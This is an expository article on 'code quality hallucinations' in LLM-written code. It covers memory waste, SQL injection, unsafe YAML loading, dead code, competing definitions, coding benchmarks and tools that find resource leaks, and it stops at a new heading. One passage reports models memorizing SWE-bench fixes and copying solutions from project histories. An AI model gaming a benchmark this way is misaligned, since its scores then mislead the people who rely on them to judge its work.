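# Code-quality hallucinations in LLM-generated code: resource mishandling, security weaknesses and code smells

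## How generated code is judged: tests, quality and hallucination

Large language models (LLMs) now write a large share of new software. Much of that code does what the user wanted, but some of it also uses far more memory than it needs, leaves an opening for attackers, or is hard to change later. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) named such defects "code quality hallucinations" and sorted them into resource mishandling, security vulnerabilities and code smells. Code smells are patterns that make code hard to maintain even though it works.

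A short function can contain one of each. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that takes a website's log file and a user's name, looks up that user's number in a database, and counts the user's visits. Each line of the log begins with a user number. The model might return this Python code:

```python
def count_visits(log_path, username, db):
    with open(log_path) as f:
        lines = f.read().splitlines()
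    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + username + "'"
    row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
    if row is None:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for line in lines:
        if line.split(",")[0] == str(row[0]):
            total += 1
    if total < 0:
        return None
    return total
```

The user tries it on a log of three lines, two of them from a user called ana:

```python
assert count_visits("small_log.csv", "ana", db) == 2
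assert count_visits("small_log.csv", "nobody", db) == 0
```

Both checks pass, but the third line of the function reads the whole file into memory and then makes a second copy, split into lines. This is harmless for a three-line file, but with a log larger than the machine's memory, the program becomes very slow or crashes. Reading one line at a time would give the same count without holding the whole file in memory.

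The next line pastes the user's name into a database command. Somebody who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name makes the condition true for every user, so the function counts the visits of whichever user the database returns first. The standard fix is to pass the name to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data.

The branch under `if total < 0` never runs, because the total starts at zero and only goes up. The check takes almost no computing time, but the next programmer has to work out why it is there.

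### What a test can show

A test runs a program on a fixed input and compares its output with the expected one. A pass shows only that the program gave the right answer for that input, on that machine, on that occasion. Lee and colleagues likewise criticize the simple test cases in common benchmarks for covering only part of what a program does when it runs.

Tests could expose two of the three defects. A test with a very large log and a memory cap would expose the first. A test with a user named O'Brien would expose the second, the security weakness, because the apostrophe ends the quoted name early and the database rejects the command. No test input would expose the unused branch, because deleting it doesn't change the output, so a person or a tool has to inspect the code to find it.

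Functional requirements specify what a program should do, while non-functional requirements specify how it should do it, including how fast, safely and readably. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* that non-functional requirements are usually implicit. In one of their examples, the request for a function to check a YAML configuration file listed what the function should accept and reject but did not mention safety. The human-written version read the file with `safe_load`, while the model's version used plain `load`, which in older versions of Python's YAML library can execute code hidden in the file.

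Few everyday requests state such a requirement explicitly, but when one does, a test can enforce it. For example, the prompt for one task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a replacement for part of a graph library and requires it to run at least 5,000 times faster than the original.

### From a request to a program

An LLM writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the request and the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, then selects one and adds it to the text, without running the code. Developers train these models on huge collections of existing code, so the probable continuation is roughly what programmers tend to write at that point. Later training shifts the probabilities towards answers that users or automatic graders prefer. The selection is usually partly random, so the same request can yield different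 programs. Zhang and colleagues drew ten from each model for every task.

A coding agent adds that missing step by putting the model in a loop with tools, so that it can read a project's files, edit them, run commands and see the results before it continues. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a typical exercise, in which the agent receives a repository (a project's files and their history) and a description of a problem, and has to produce a patch (a set of changes) that fixes the problem. An agent that sees a failing test can try again, but it gets no comparable signal about an unsafe query unless it also has a tool that reports unsafe queries.

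The usual score for short programs is pass@1, the probability that a single program from the model passes all the hidden tests for a task, averaged over a benchmark's tasks. It belongs to a family of measures that Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, describes: pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it, researchers draw n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

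pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If three programs out of ten pass, pass@1 is 30%, and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

The score depends on how good the tests are. EvalPlus expanded HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 short Python problems, to 80 times as many tests. With the added tests, pass@k fell by up to 28.9% and the ranking of models changed. Even with a perfect set of input-output tests, the log counter would get the same score with or without its unused branch.

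### Why passing tests no longer separates strong models

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so near the top that the remaining differences mean little. HumanEval reached that point some time ago. SvelteBench, a small benchmark for a web-programming framework, is another example, with 31 entries tied at a pass@1 of 100%. They include GPT-6 Astra and Gemma 4 31B, an open model with only 31 billion parameters.

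Scores on harder benchmarks have also approached the maximum. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a patch counts only if it passes every test in two hidden sets, one that fails on the old code and one that already passes before the fix. In August 2024, the best agent solved 20% of the original benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for fairness, the leading model scored 97.00% and the third scored 96.20% as of September 1, 2026. The evaluation company vals.ai has since archived the benchmark as saturated.

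The 97% score probably reflects some memorization. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the flawed tasks had hidden tests that check for something the task description never mentions. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other task would score about 84%. A score of 97% allows only 15 failures, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks. Good guesses may explain some of those passes, but memorization probably explains others, because every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced the parameter.

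OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, as before, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Lax testing was the fault human reviewers picked most often in 9.4% of the tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' change histories.

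Strong models still differ when the grading goes beyond tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks and grading criteria were written by more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The criteria are meant to establish whether a maintainer could accept the patch, so they cover matters that the prompt leaves out, such as reusing the project's existing code, following its conventions, and fixing a bug everywhere it occurs. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, while the lowest of the eight models in Cognition's comparison scored 17.7%. The same eight models all scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version. On SvelteBench, Opus 5.5 scores 93.3%, which is lower than the small Gemma model's score.

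Cognition has a stake in how people measure coding agents because it sells one. The score also mixes correctness with quality, so readers cannot tell from a low score alone which was lacking. The top of the table may have changed, because two weeks later Anthropic announced a new model with further gains in coding (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What quality means

Software engineers had terms for code quality long before LLMs wrote code. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, whose current edition is ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics, four of which matter here. Functional suitability is the capability to provide functions that meet users' stated and implied needs. It includes functional correctness, the capability to give accurate results. Performance efficiency concerns time and resources,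 including processor time, memory, storage and network devices. According to the summary in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a reference page for software architects, security means protecting information so that people and programs get only the access they are entitled to, and maintainability is how easily the people responsible for a product can modify it.

The log counter does well on the first characteristic, at least for the inputs in its tests, and has one defect under each of the others. The standard defines efficiency relative to specified limits on time and resources, but the user who asked for the log counter specified none. Researchers usually use a reference solution instead, which is a trusted program for the same task, and measure how much more time or memory the generated code uses.

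The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that numbers each kind of software weakness. The pasted-together database query, for example, is CWE-89. A weakness that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability. Studies of generated code commonly report their findings by CWE number, so that results from different tools and programming languages share the same labels.

High test scores go along with quality to some extent. When Kadam compared thirteen current models, maintainability and security rose with the models' general capability, but efficiency did not. The link can be very weak between individual programs. On one set of C# tasks, which the same review cites, the correlation between correctness and structural quality was 0.075, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none.

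### Ways of finding defects

Static analysis checks source code against rules without running it. Some analysers, such as Pylint, look mainly for untidy or suspicious code. Others, such as Bandit and CodeQL, look for security weaknesses and would suit the log counter's query. The method takes few resources and is repeatable, but different analysers often give different results for the same program.

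Running tests applies the method of the two checks above on a larger scale. Someone has to supply the inputs and correct answers, but the tests provide direct evidence of how the code behaves, which static analysis cannot provide.

Profiling measures how long each part of a running program takes and how much memory it holds. Timings vary from run to run, so some researchers count the processor instructions that a program executes instead. A profiler would find nothing wrong with the log counter on a three-line file, because the problem only has a measurable effect on time or memory when the input is large enough.

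A security test runs a known attack on the program and checks whether it succeeds. Here it would submit the name with the stray quotation marks and check whose visits the program returned. Careful studies give credit only to programs that also pass the ordinary tests, because a program that does nothing would also resist the attack.

An LLM can also act as a judge, reading the code, often with a list of criteria, and grading it or picking the better of two versions. It can assess things that no written rule covers, such as whether a name is misleading, but renaming a variable alone can change the grade.

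In human review, experienced developers read the code and decide whether they would accept it. This is slow and expensive, but it remains the standard for judging automatic methods. Reviewers also find obstacles to real use that no benchmark score reflects.

### Hallucination in ordinary text

The word "hallucination" comes from research on prose, where Zhang and colleagues give the usual division into three kinds of conflict. Output can conflict with the input, as when a summary reports a resignation that the article never mentions. It can conflict with itself, as when a biography gives its subject two different birth years. Or it can conflict with facts about the world, as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

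Code has some clear parallels. A program that sorts a list in the wrong order conflicts with the request, and a call to a library function that does not exist conflicts with the facts. The log counter is a harder case because it does what the user asked and every function it calls exists. If it conflicts with anything, it conflicts with requirements the user never wrote down.

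## What counts as a code-quality hallucination

Lee and colleagues avoid the question of what such code conflicts with. They merged the classifications from earlier papers and sorted the result by the error observable in the code, whatever its cause. They see this as an advantage because the same labels then fit any model's output, regardless of the model's design or training data.

The taxonomy has four main categories. A syntactic hallucination is code that cannot be parsed, because it breaks a grammar rule or because the model stopped writing partway through. A runtime execution hallucination parses but crashes, for example because it calls a library function with a parameter the function does not accept, or uses an undefined variable. A functional correctness hallucination runs to the end but does the wrong thing. A code quality hallucination introduces a resource, security or performance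 risk, and may occur in a program that does everything the user asked.

### The three subtypes

Resource mishandling covers code that manages a computer's resources badly, consuming too much or allocating memory inefficiently, and that may eventually fail. Lee and colleagues list data processing that runs out of memory, calculations that overflow (produce a number too large for the space reserved for it), and inefficient loops. They took the memory and overflow examples from CodeHalu, an earlier scheme that sorts hallucinations by running the code. The general description also covers a file that the program opens and never closes, though this is not one of their examples.

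The security vulnerability subtype covers weaknesses that expose a system to attack or unauthorized access. Its examples are faulty input checks, use of memory the program has already released, and null-pointer dereferences, where the program follows a reference that points to nothing. Lee and colleagues found only two papers to base it on, one of which is a security study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues.

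Lee and colleagues use "code smell" more narrowly than most programmers do, to mean code that is hard to maintain because some of it is extraneous, such as dead code, assignments that have no effect, or empty functions. The log counter's unused branch fits this definition. A tangled function of 400 lines would not fit if every line did some work, although programmers usually call that a smell too.

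*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025), a case study on car software, uses the same taxonomy but describes code smells as poorly structured or overly complex code. That description covers the 400-line function but arguably not a short, tidy branch that never runs. Two studies could therefore cite the same taxonomy but count different things as code smells.

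The car study cannot show which reading works better, because it recorded no quality defects. Pavel and colleagues asked ten models to write a program that turns off the windshield wipers when the hood is open. They took points off for compilation errors, runtime errors and misuse of the vehicle's signals, but not for code smells.

### The studies behind the category

Zhang and colleagues are the only source that Lee and colleagues cite for all three subtypes. Their annotators compared model-written code with human-written solutions to 230 tasks from real Python projects and sorted the hallucinations into three groups. Conflicts with the task's requirements made up 43.53%, conflicts with factual knowledge (such as how a library works) 31.91%, and conflicts with the surrounding project 24.56%. Most of the requirement conflicts were functional. Violations of non-functional requirements, which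 Zhang and colleagues divide into security, performance, style and code smell, accounted for 6.86% of all hallucinations. Their examples of code smells are overly complex functions and too many global variables, so the car study's wording is closer to theirs than Lee and colleagues' definition is.

Violations of non-functional requirements made up 6.86% of the hallucinations, not of the programs, and that share depends heavily on how often the models failed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and five open models with at most 7 billion parameters. The best of the six had a pass@1 of 10.4%, and two scored 0.04%. When nearly every program fails outright, those failures dominate the count. If a newer model made 90% fewer mistakes of every other type but violated non-functional requirements just as often, the share of these violations would rise from about 7% to about 42%,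 even though the code was no less safe and no slower. The old percentage is a poor guide to current models.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Evaluating Hallucinations in LLM-Powered Code Generation*, examined 3,084 short Python programs from three models of the same era and found 2,119 hallucinations. They used five categories:

- intent conflicting (32.1%), where the code does something other than what the user wanted
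- context inconsistency (31.8%), where the code broadly follows the task but gets a detail such as a condition or a constant wrong
- repetition (17.3%), where the model writes the same thing again, sometimes dozens of times
- knowledge conflicting (15.1%), where the code misuses a library or a variable
- dead code (3.2%), which may run but produces a result that nothing uses.

Repetition and dead code are the categories that relate to code quality. Liu and colleagues write that repetition can slow a program down and make it harder to maintain, and that dead code adds complexity. Lee and colleagues name dead code in their definition of a smell. They don't name repetition, which was more than five times as common as dead code, but their word "extraneous" presumably covers both.

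The quality defects in these samples rarely occurred alone. In every category Liu and colleagues examined, no more than a tenth of the programs with that type of hallucination passed all their tests. They treat dead code mainly as a sign that something else is wrong with a program. We can learn little from this about dead code in the output of a model that passes nearly every test.

Liu and colleagues do not count simple syntax errors or forgotten boundary cases as hallucinations, because such code contradicts neither the prompt nor its own context. They attribute nearly a fifth of the faulty code to causes of this kind. Lee and colleagues' combined taxonomy includes both, so it is broader than Liu and colleagues' classification even apart from code quality.

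### Where the categories overlap

Sorting by observable error is harder when the error appears only under some conditions, as with the log counter's memory use. Lee and colleagues list running out of memory under resource mishandling, but a crash in otherwise valid code also meets their definition of a runtime execution hallucination. An overflow may stop the program or silently produce a wrong number, which would be a failure of functional correctness. They list a null-pointer dereference as a security flaw, though users typically see a crash. They also list "incomplete generation" as both a syntactic hallucination and a code smell. Whether the fragment parses would be a sensible dividing line, but they do not draw one.

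The quality subtypes also overlap. If strangers can upload logs to the website, one of them can crash the counter with an enormous file, and the wasted memory becomes a security weakness, which the CWE catalogue lists as CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption. Repeated code can be both a smell and a waste of time.

Zhang and colleagues' YAML example, in which the model called `yaml.load` where the human author had used `safe_load`, shows how many labels can attach to a single line. The model's function receives a variable called `file_content`, but the line in question is

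```python
file_data = yaml.load(spec_content)
```

Unless `spec_content` is defined elsewhere in the file, the function crashes here before it reads any YAML, which makes this an invalid reference and so a runtime hallucination. If the name is corrected, the result depends on the library version. An old version reads the file, with the security risk that Zhang and colleagues had in mind. Since version 6.0, `load` has required callers to specify how to load the file, so the same line still crashes, but now because the model misused the library.

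Even researchers who adopt the taxonomy do not always classify hallucinations by what they observe. In the car study, one wiper program ran but left the wipers on while the hood was open. This is clearly a functional failure, but Pavel and colleagues classified it as an API knowledge conflict, a runtime category named for a probable cause. Counting hallucinations by type requires a rule for choosing between labels, and Lee and colleagues do not provide one.

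### The dispute over the word

A larger disagreement concerns whether quality defects are hallucinations in the first place. The case for saying yes runs roughly as follows:

1. A model hallucinates when its output conflicts with the input, with itself or with the facts.
2. A request for code includes requirements that the user does not write down, such as safety and reasonable speed.
3. Code that violates such a requirement therefore conflicts with the input, and is a hallucination.

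Zhang and colleagues come close to making this argument. They match violations of functional and non-functional requirements with the input conflicts known from research on prose.

The weak point in this argument is the step from what users want to what the input contains. The person who asked for a configuration checker would undoubtedly prefer one that does not run an attacker's commands, but somebody has to decide which unstated wishes count. Zhang and colleagues' annotators could consult a human-written solution, which in this case used `safe_load`. Had it used plain `load`, as many programmers once did, the comparison would have revealed no conflict. Likewise, a user whose logs never exceed a thousand lines may have no unstated requirement about memory. Almost every program, including most that people write by hand, also falls short of some reasonable wish, so calling every such shortfall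 a hallucination would not identify a problem specific to language models.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) reserves "hallucination" for ungrounded generation, in which a model introduces a thing, a property or a claim that does not exist or cannot hold, and treats every other fault as an ordinary error. As a practical test, it suggests asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what the code is grounded in. A sorting function with a wrong boundary is an error, since the algorithm is real and needs only a small correction. A program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, since no such module exists and debugging cannot make the import work.

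Earlier taxonomies, including that of Lee and colleagues, start from tasks that have a solution, so a failed test could indicate either a bug or a fabrication. Partly to avoid this ambiguity, Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 impossible requests, such as ones that name a nonexistent package or contradict a theorem. Across 17 open-weight models, 54% of the answers were ungrounded code.

The debugger test distinguishes less than it first appears to, because replacing `load` with `safe_load` and replacing an invented function with a real one both swap one call for another. The two cases differ in that `load` exists and the invented function does not. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge a boundary problem when a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose. They call this an error if the function could meet the requirement on some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims behavior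 that the function does not have.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. They define hallucinated code as code that would work if the made-up functions or arguments in it were real. They compare a syntax error to a grammatical mistake in a sentence, which nobody would call a hallucination.

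*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations narrowly, requiring fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported elements, but applies the definition inconsistently. It classifies wrong logic as a mistake rather than a hallucination, yet its table of hallucinations includes logic violations. The table also includes an algorithm whose quadratic running time makes it too slow for a performance-critical task, although nothing about the algorithm is fabricated.

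A third definition, from *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), counts code as a hallucination if it is functionally incorrect, regardless of grounding or unstated wishes. They judge correctness by running tests, and argue that the outcome is what matters in practice, whatever the root cause. They are building a detector that uses a model's internal attention patterns to predict whether a program is correct before anyone runs it. They mention security flaws and memory leaks as problems of generated code, but their definition excludes both whenever the tests pass.

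### Five cases

Ordinary code can count as a hallucination under one definition and not under another. Each program in the table passes its usual tests unless the defect makes it crash. The invented parameter is `safe=True`, added to a call to `yaml.load`. The false comment, "input is sanitized" (cleaned of anything harmful), appears above a database query that uses the raw input.

| Defect | Violates a stated or implied requirement | Contains something ungrounded | Functionally incorrect |
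|---|---|---|---|
| `yaml.load` on a stranger's file | Yes | No | No |
| A file that the program never closes | Yes | No | No |
| A needlessly slow loop | Yes | No | No |
| An invented `safe` parameter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A comment that falsely says the input is sanitized | Yes, because of the unsafe query | Yes, because of the comment | No |

Only the invented parameter counts as a hallucination under every definition. Lee and colleagues would file it under runtime execution rather than quality defects, because Python rejects the unknown parameter. Zhang and colleagues found a model passing a nonexistent `year` parameter to Python's `timedelta` function. In JavaScript the outcome can be worse, because many functions accept a set of options and ignore any they do not recognize. The program would then pass its tests but run without the protection its author thought it had.

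Small additions could change several of the other answers. A test with a time limit would make the slow loop functionally incorrect, and a test that opened thousands of files might do the same for the code that leaves its file unclosed. If the model added a comment saying that the `yaml.load` call was safe for untrusted files, Dasu and colleagues would have to call the result a hallucination, even though the program would behave the same.

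Researchers who favor a narrow definition also disagree about the false comment. Miranda-Pena and colleagues would not count it, since the program calls nothing that doesn't exist. Dasu and colleagues consider it a serious case, because the code runs and only the claim is wrong. In their experiment, 43% of hallucinations were false claims of this kind, made in a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation. Almost all of these came from requests that were impossible to satisfy, where a model that writes code at all is likely to overstate what the code does. On the solvable requests used as controls, they appeared in only about eight of 1,547 answers. False claims of safety may therefore be rare in everyday use, at least for short requests like these.

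### What depends on the choice

Lee and colleagues' broad usage keeps code quality in view. A researcher who surveys hallucinations and looks only at failed tests will overlook the unsafe query, which can cause harm even when the function returns the right number. But the broad usage also means that the word no longer indicates a cause or a remedy. Showing a model the correct documentation may well prevent an invented parameter, but it is much less clear why it would prevent a slow loop that uses only real functions, correctly called.

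The narrow usage is a better guide to remedies. Dasu and colleagues found that 47% of the hallucinations in their experiment tried to install, import or call something that does not exist, and software can check for that automatically against a list of published packages. Fabrication also creates a separate danger, because an attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent and wait for developers to install it. When a request named a nonexistent package for cleaning up HTML submitted by users, one model in the study explained how to install it and attributed it to Microsoft. But someone who looks only for ungrounded content will miss the log counter, since everything in it is real and it contains no false claims.

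Equating hallucination with functional incorrectness takes the least labeling effort. Tests can produce thousands of yes-or-no labels without human judgment, which Voronkova and colleagues need to train a detector. However, the labels are only as reliable as the tests, and a detector trained on them is not trained to flag a leak or an unsafe query in a program that passed.

The choice matters most when people compare results across studies. Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that models used nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of their answers, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures aren't comparable with the 54% reported by Dasu and colleagues, whose requests were designed to be impossible, or the 6.86% reported by Zhang and colleagues, which is not a share of answers.

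*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) uses "bug" as the general term and treats hallucination as one of the causes of bugs. This is closer to how programmers talk, although few would call an unused branch a bug. "Code quality hallucination" is best read as the name of a category in one taxonomy, and doesn't imply that the model made anything up. An attacker can exploit the log counter's query whatever the defect is called, and researchers can measure the counter's memory use or look up the query flaw's CWE number without settling what a hallucination is.

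## Exhausted memory and unreleased resources

At its peak, the log counter needs about 13 gigabytes of memory to process a 4-gigabyte log with 40-character lines, which is more than an 8-gigabyte machine has. It holds two copies of the text, and Python adds roughly 50 bytes of bookkeeping to each line.

Programs exceed other limits in much the same way. The stack, the area of memory that stores unfinished function calls, is fairly small. A function that adds up a list by calling itself on the rest of the list works for ten numbers, but by default Python stops it after about 1,000 nested calls. A signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, and any larger result overflows. A loop can also run forever. A binary search repeatedly halves the range between `low` and `high`, but if the midpoint rounds down and the code sets `low = mid` when the two are neighbors, the range stops shrinking.

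### Which limits generated programs hit

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected failing programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems in four languages. They used an LLM to sort the errors by cause, after checking its labels against 600 that people had assigned. Three of the categories concern resources, and the table shows each category's share of the runtime errors in each language.

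| Cause of the runtime error | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of memory | 32.0% | 10.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Recursion too deep or endless | 1.2% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 2.9% |
| Numeric overflow | 4.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 44.0% |

The overflow row mostly reflects which languages report overflows. Rust's debug mode stops a program when a calculation overflows, whereas C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number and no error message. One Rust program in the study crashed because it computed `d.pow(n)` without limiting the size of `n`. Researchers find similar mistakes in generated C programs through formal verification, which analyzes a program's possible executions mathematically. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one verification tool, lists unchecked arithmetic among the typical defects.

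Nogueira and colleagues attribute the low memory figures for Java and Rust to automatic memory management. This can only be part of the explanation, because automatic management frees only memory the program has finished with and so would not fix the log counter. They also mention that C programs often allocate excessively large arrays, which seems a more direct cause.

A stronger model can make more recursion errors than a weaker one. In Java, GPT-4.1-mini had far fewer runtime errors than the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (345 compared with 913), but more recursion errors (103 compared with 72). Nogueira and colleagues suggest that programs with fewer early mistakes run long enough to reach deep recursion. The newest model in the study, gpt-oss-120b, had only 28 recursion errors.

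Error messages didn't help the models much. Given up to two further attempts after seeing them, the models fully repaired only about 5% of the out-of-memory errors and 3% of the recursion errors. Fixing a program that runs out of memory may take a different algorithm rather than the one extra line that fixes a missing import.

These percentages are shares of errors, so they don't measure how often a generated program runs out of memory. They probably also understate memory and recursion problems, because the LLM tended to label unexplained crashes as out-of-bounds errors. The study excluded programs that timed out, so endless loops aren't counted.

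### How CodeHalu defines and counts resource failures

Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, the source of Lee and colleagues' memory and overflow examples, studied Python code and assumed that a failure pattern is a common hallucination if it appears frequently in code from several models. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Take a programming problem that comes with tests, and include time and memory limits in the prompt.
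2. Have each model write a program.
3. Record a failure if the text of the program has broken down, for example into gibberish or endless repetition.
4. Run the program on every test, one by one, and record any crash or wrong result.
5. Merge identical failures and count how often each occurs.

Using 17 models, Tian and colleagues applied this to APPS, a collection of fairly difficult programming problems. They found 18 recurring kinds of failure, which they grouped by hand into four types: mapping, naming, resource and logic hallucinations.

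The resource type has two subtypes. In a "physical constraint" hallucination, such as the recursive sum, the model underestimates what its code will consume, and the code fails because it exceeds the available memory, the stack depth or another physical limit. In a "computational boundary" hallucination, the model misjudges a numerical limit or where a loop should end, so the code fails through overflow or a badly controlled loop, as in the binary search. Overflow is less common in Python than in most languages because its integers grow as needed, but floating-point calculations such as `math.exp(1000)` still trigger it.

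The published rates are now of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and early 2024. Physical constraint failures ranged from 0.20% for GPT-4 (one sample out of 491) to 37.07% for Claude 3 Haiku. Computational boundary failures ranged from 0% for LLaMA-2-7B to 28.33% for MagicCoder-7B, with GPT-4 at 3.76%. Tian and colleagues built each part of the benchmark from problems that had frequently produced the failure in question, so even at the time the rates did not estimate how often the models failed in ordinary use.

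A low rate can also be misleading. Tian and colleagues credit LLaMA-2 with taking resource limits into account, but its programs may instead crash on mistakes such as undefined variables before they can overflow. LLaMA-2-7B failed 78.46% of the time on the part of the benchmark that covers such mistakes.

A more basic limitation is that CodeHalu detects a resource problem only if the program fails during a test. A program that leaks a small amount of a resource with each request can pass every test.

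### A server that loses one handle a second

A resource leak occurs when a program fails to release a finite resource, such as an open file, a network connection or a database connection. The operating system gives a program a numbered handle for each file or connection it opens, and limits how many it can hold. Suppose a server uses this Python function to read small files that users upload:

```python
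def load_upload(path):
    fd = os.open(path, os.O_RDONLY)
    data = parse(os.read(fd, 65536))
    os.close(fd)
    return data
```

If `parse` raises an error because a file is malformed, Python leaves the function before it reaches `os.close`. The file handle stays open even if the server catches the error and sends the user a message.

Many Linux systems allow a program 1,024 handles by default. Standard input, output and error take three from the start, which leaves 1,021. If the server receives 100 requests a second and 1% of the files are malformed, it loses one handle a second. After 1,021 seconds, or about 17 minutes, it can't open another file or accept another connection. In practice it runs out slightly sooner, because requests in progress need handles too.

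A test with 50 requests would not reveal this leak. If each file has a 1% chance of being malformed, there is a 61% chance that the test includes no malformed files. Even if every file were malformed, the server would lose only 50 handles and would still respond correctly to each request. The operating system also reclaims all the handles when the program exits, so leaks do not build up from one test run to the next. With one malformed file in 10,000, the server would last more than 28 hours, so an overnight test would also pass.

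The repair is to close the handle on every path out of the function:

```python
def load_upload(path):
    fd = os.open(path, os.O_RDONLY)
    try:
        return parse(os.read(fd, 65536))
    finally:
        os.close(fd)
```

Python runs the `finally` block whether or not `parse` succeeds. For ordinary files, a `with` statement has the same effect and is shorter. *ShortCoder* (2026), which teaches models to write more compact code, recommends it partly because separate `open` and `close` calls can leave files open after an error or an early return. The standard interpreter usually closes a file opened with `open` once nothing in the program refers to it, so a missing `close` does not always cause a leak. It does not do this for files opened with `os.open`.

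A network call without a timeout can exhaust a server even if the code releases everything correctly. The popular Python call `requests.get(url)` has no time limit unless the programmer sets one. If the other machine accepts the connection but never replies, the call never returns and the `finally` block never runs. Suppose a server has 50 workers, each handling one request at a time, and receives 100 requests a second, 1% of which call a service that has stopped replying. All the workers would be stuck after about 50 seconds. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) describes this risk in programs that call language models over a network, and recommends always setting a timeout and a maximum number of retries. Uncontrolled retries add load to a service that is already failing. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) notes that studies of cloud failures have repeatedly traced incidents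 to missing timeouts and uncontrolled retries.

### How tools find leaks

Static leak checkers examine paths that a test may never take. *Repairing Leaks in Resource Wrappers* (Malakar, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Java, the Resource Leak Checker. When a program creates an object such as a file or a socket, the checker records which methods the program must call on it, typically `close`. It then works out which methods the program has definitely called on the object by each point in the code. If any path reaches the end of the object's life without the required calls, the checker reports a leak. This method would find the path in the upload function on which `parse` fails, without needing a malformed file.

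The difficult part is deciding which code has to release the resource. In one of Malakar and colleagues' examples, a class called `MyWriter` opens a file, stores it and provides its own `close` method. Another function creates a `MyWriter` and never closes it. Without annotations, the checker reports the leak inside `MyWriter`, which can't close the file there because it still needs to write to it. Once annotations record that `MyWriter` owns the file, the checker reports the leak in the function that fails to close the `MyWriter`. Programmers can write these annotations by hand, and a companion tool can infer many of them.

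Analyzers for C and C++ have a related problem, because large projects wrap the standard functions for allocating and freeing memory in their own. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis*, used an LLM to identify these wrappers and a logic solver to discard paths that could never occur. Their tool found 52 leaks in seven open-source projects, compared with 19 for CodeQL and 3 for Infer, another widely used analyzer. *LeakGuard* (2025) reported 129 previously unknown leaks in projects that commercial tools had already checked extensively. Both studies examined established software projects, so they show how much detectors can miss but don't measure how often models write leaks.

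Other tools check the program while it runs. LeakSanitizer, for example, tracks the memory that a C or C++ program allocates and reports what the program fails to free, but only on paths that the program takes. Huang and colleagues tried it on the cryptographic library OpenSSL, together with a tool that generates test inputs. In 24 hours, the two tools ran more than 9.8 billion inputs but missed a leak that occurs only when two conditions hold at once.

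Memory profilers show how usage changes over time. High usage alone does not establish a leak, since the log counter uses a great deal of memory but releases it when it finishes. In *From Code Smells to Best Practices*, Abdallah, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as a leak only if the program kept consuming a resource without releasing it properly. Many of the forum posts they reviewed about leaks in machine-learning programs described ordinary inefficiency.

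A load test sends realistic traffic for hours or days while someone monitors memory and open handles. It can catch leaks that nobody suspected, provided the traffic includes the inputs that trigger them. If the programmer already suspects the error path, a much shorter test is enough. The upload server would fail within 62 requests if its handle limit were lowered to 64 and it received only malformed files. It would be even simpler to count the open handles before and after a single malformed upload.

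### How often models write leaks

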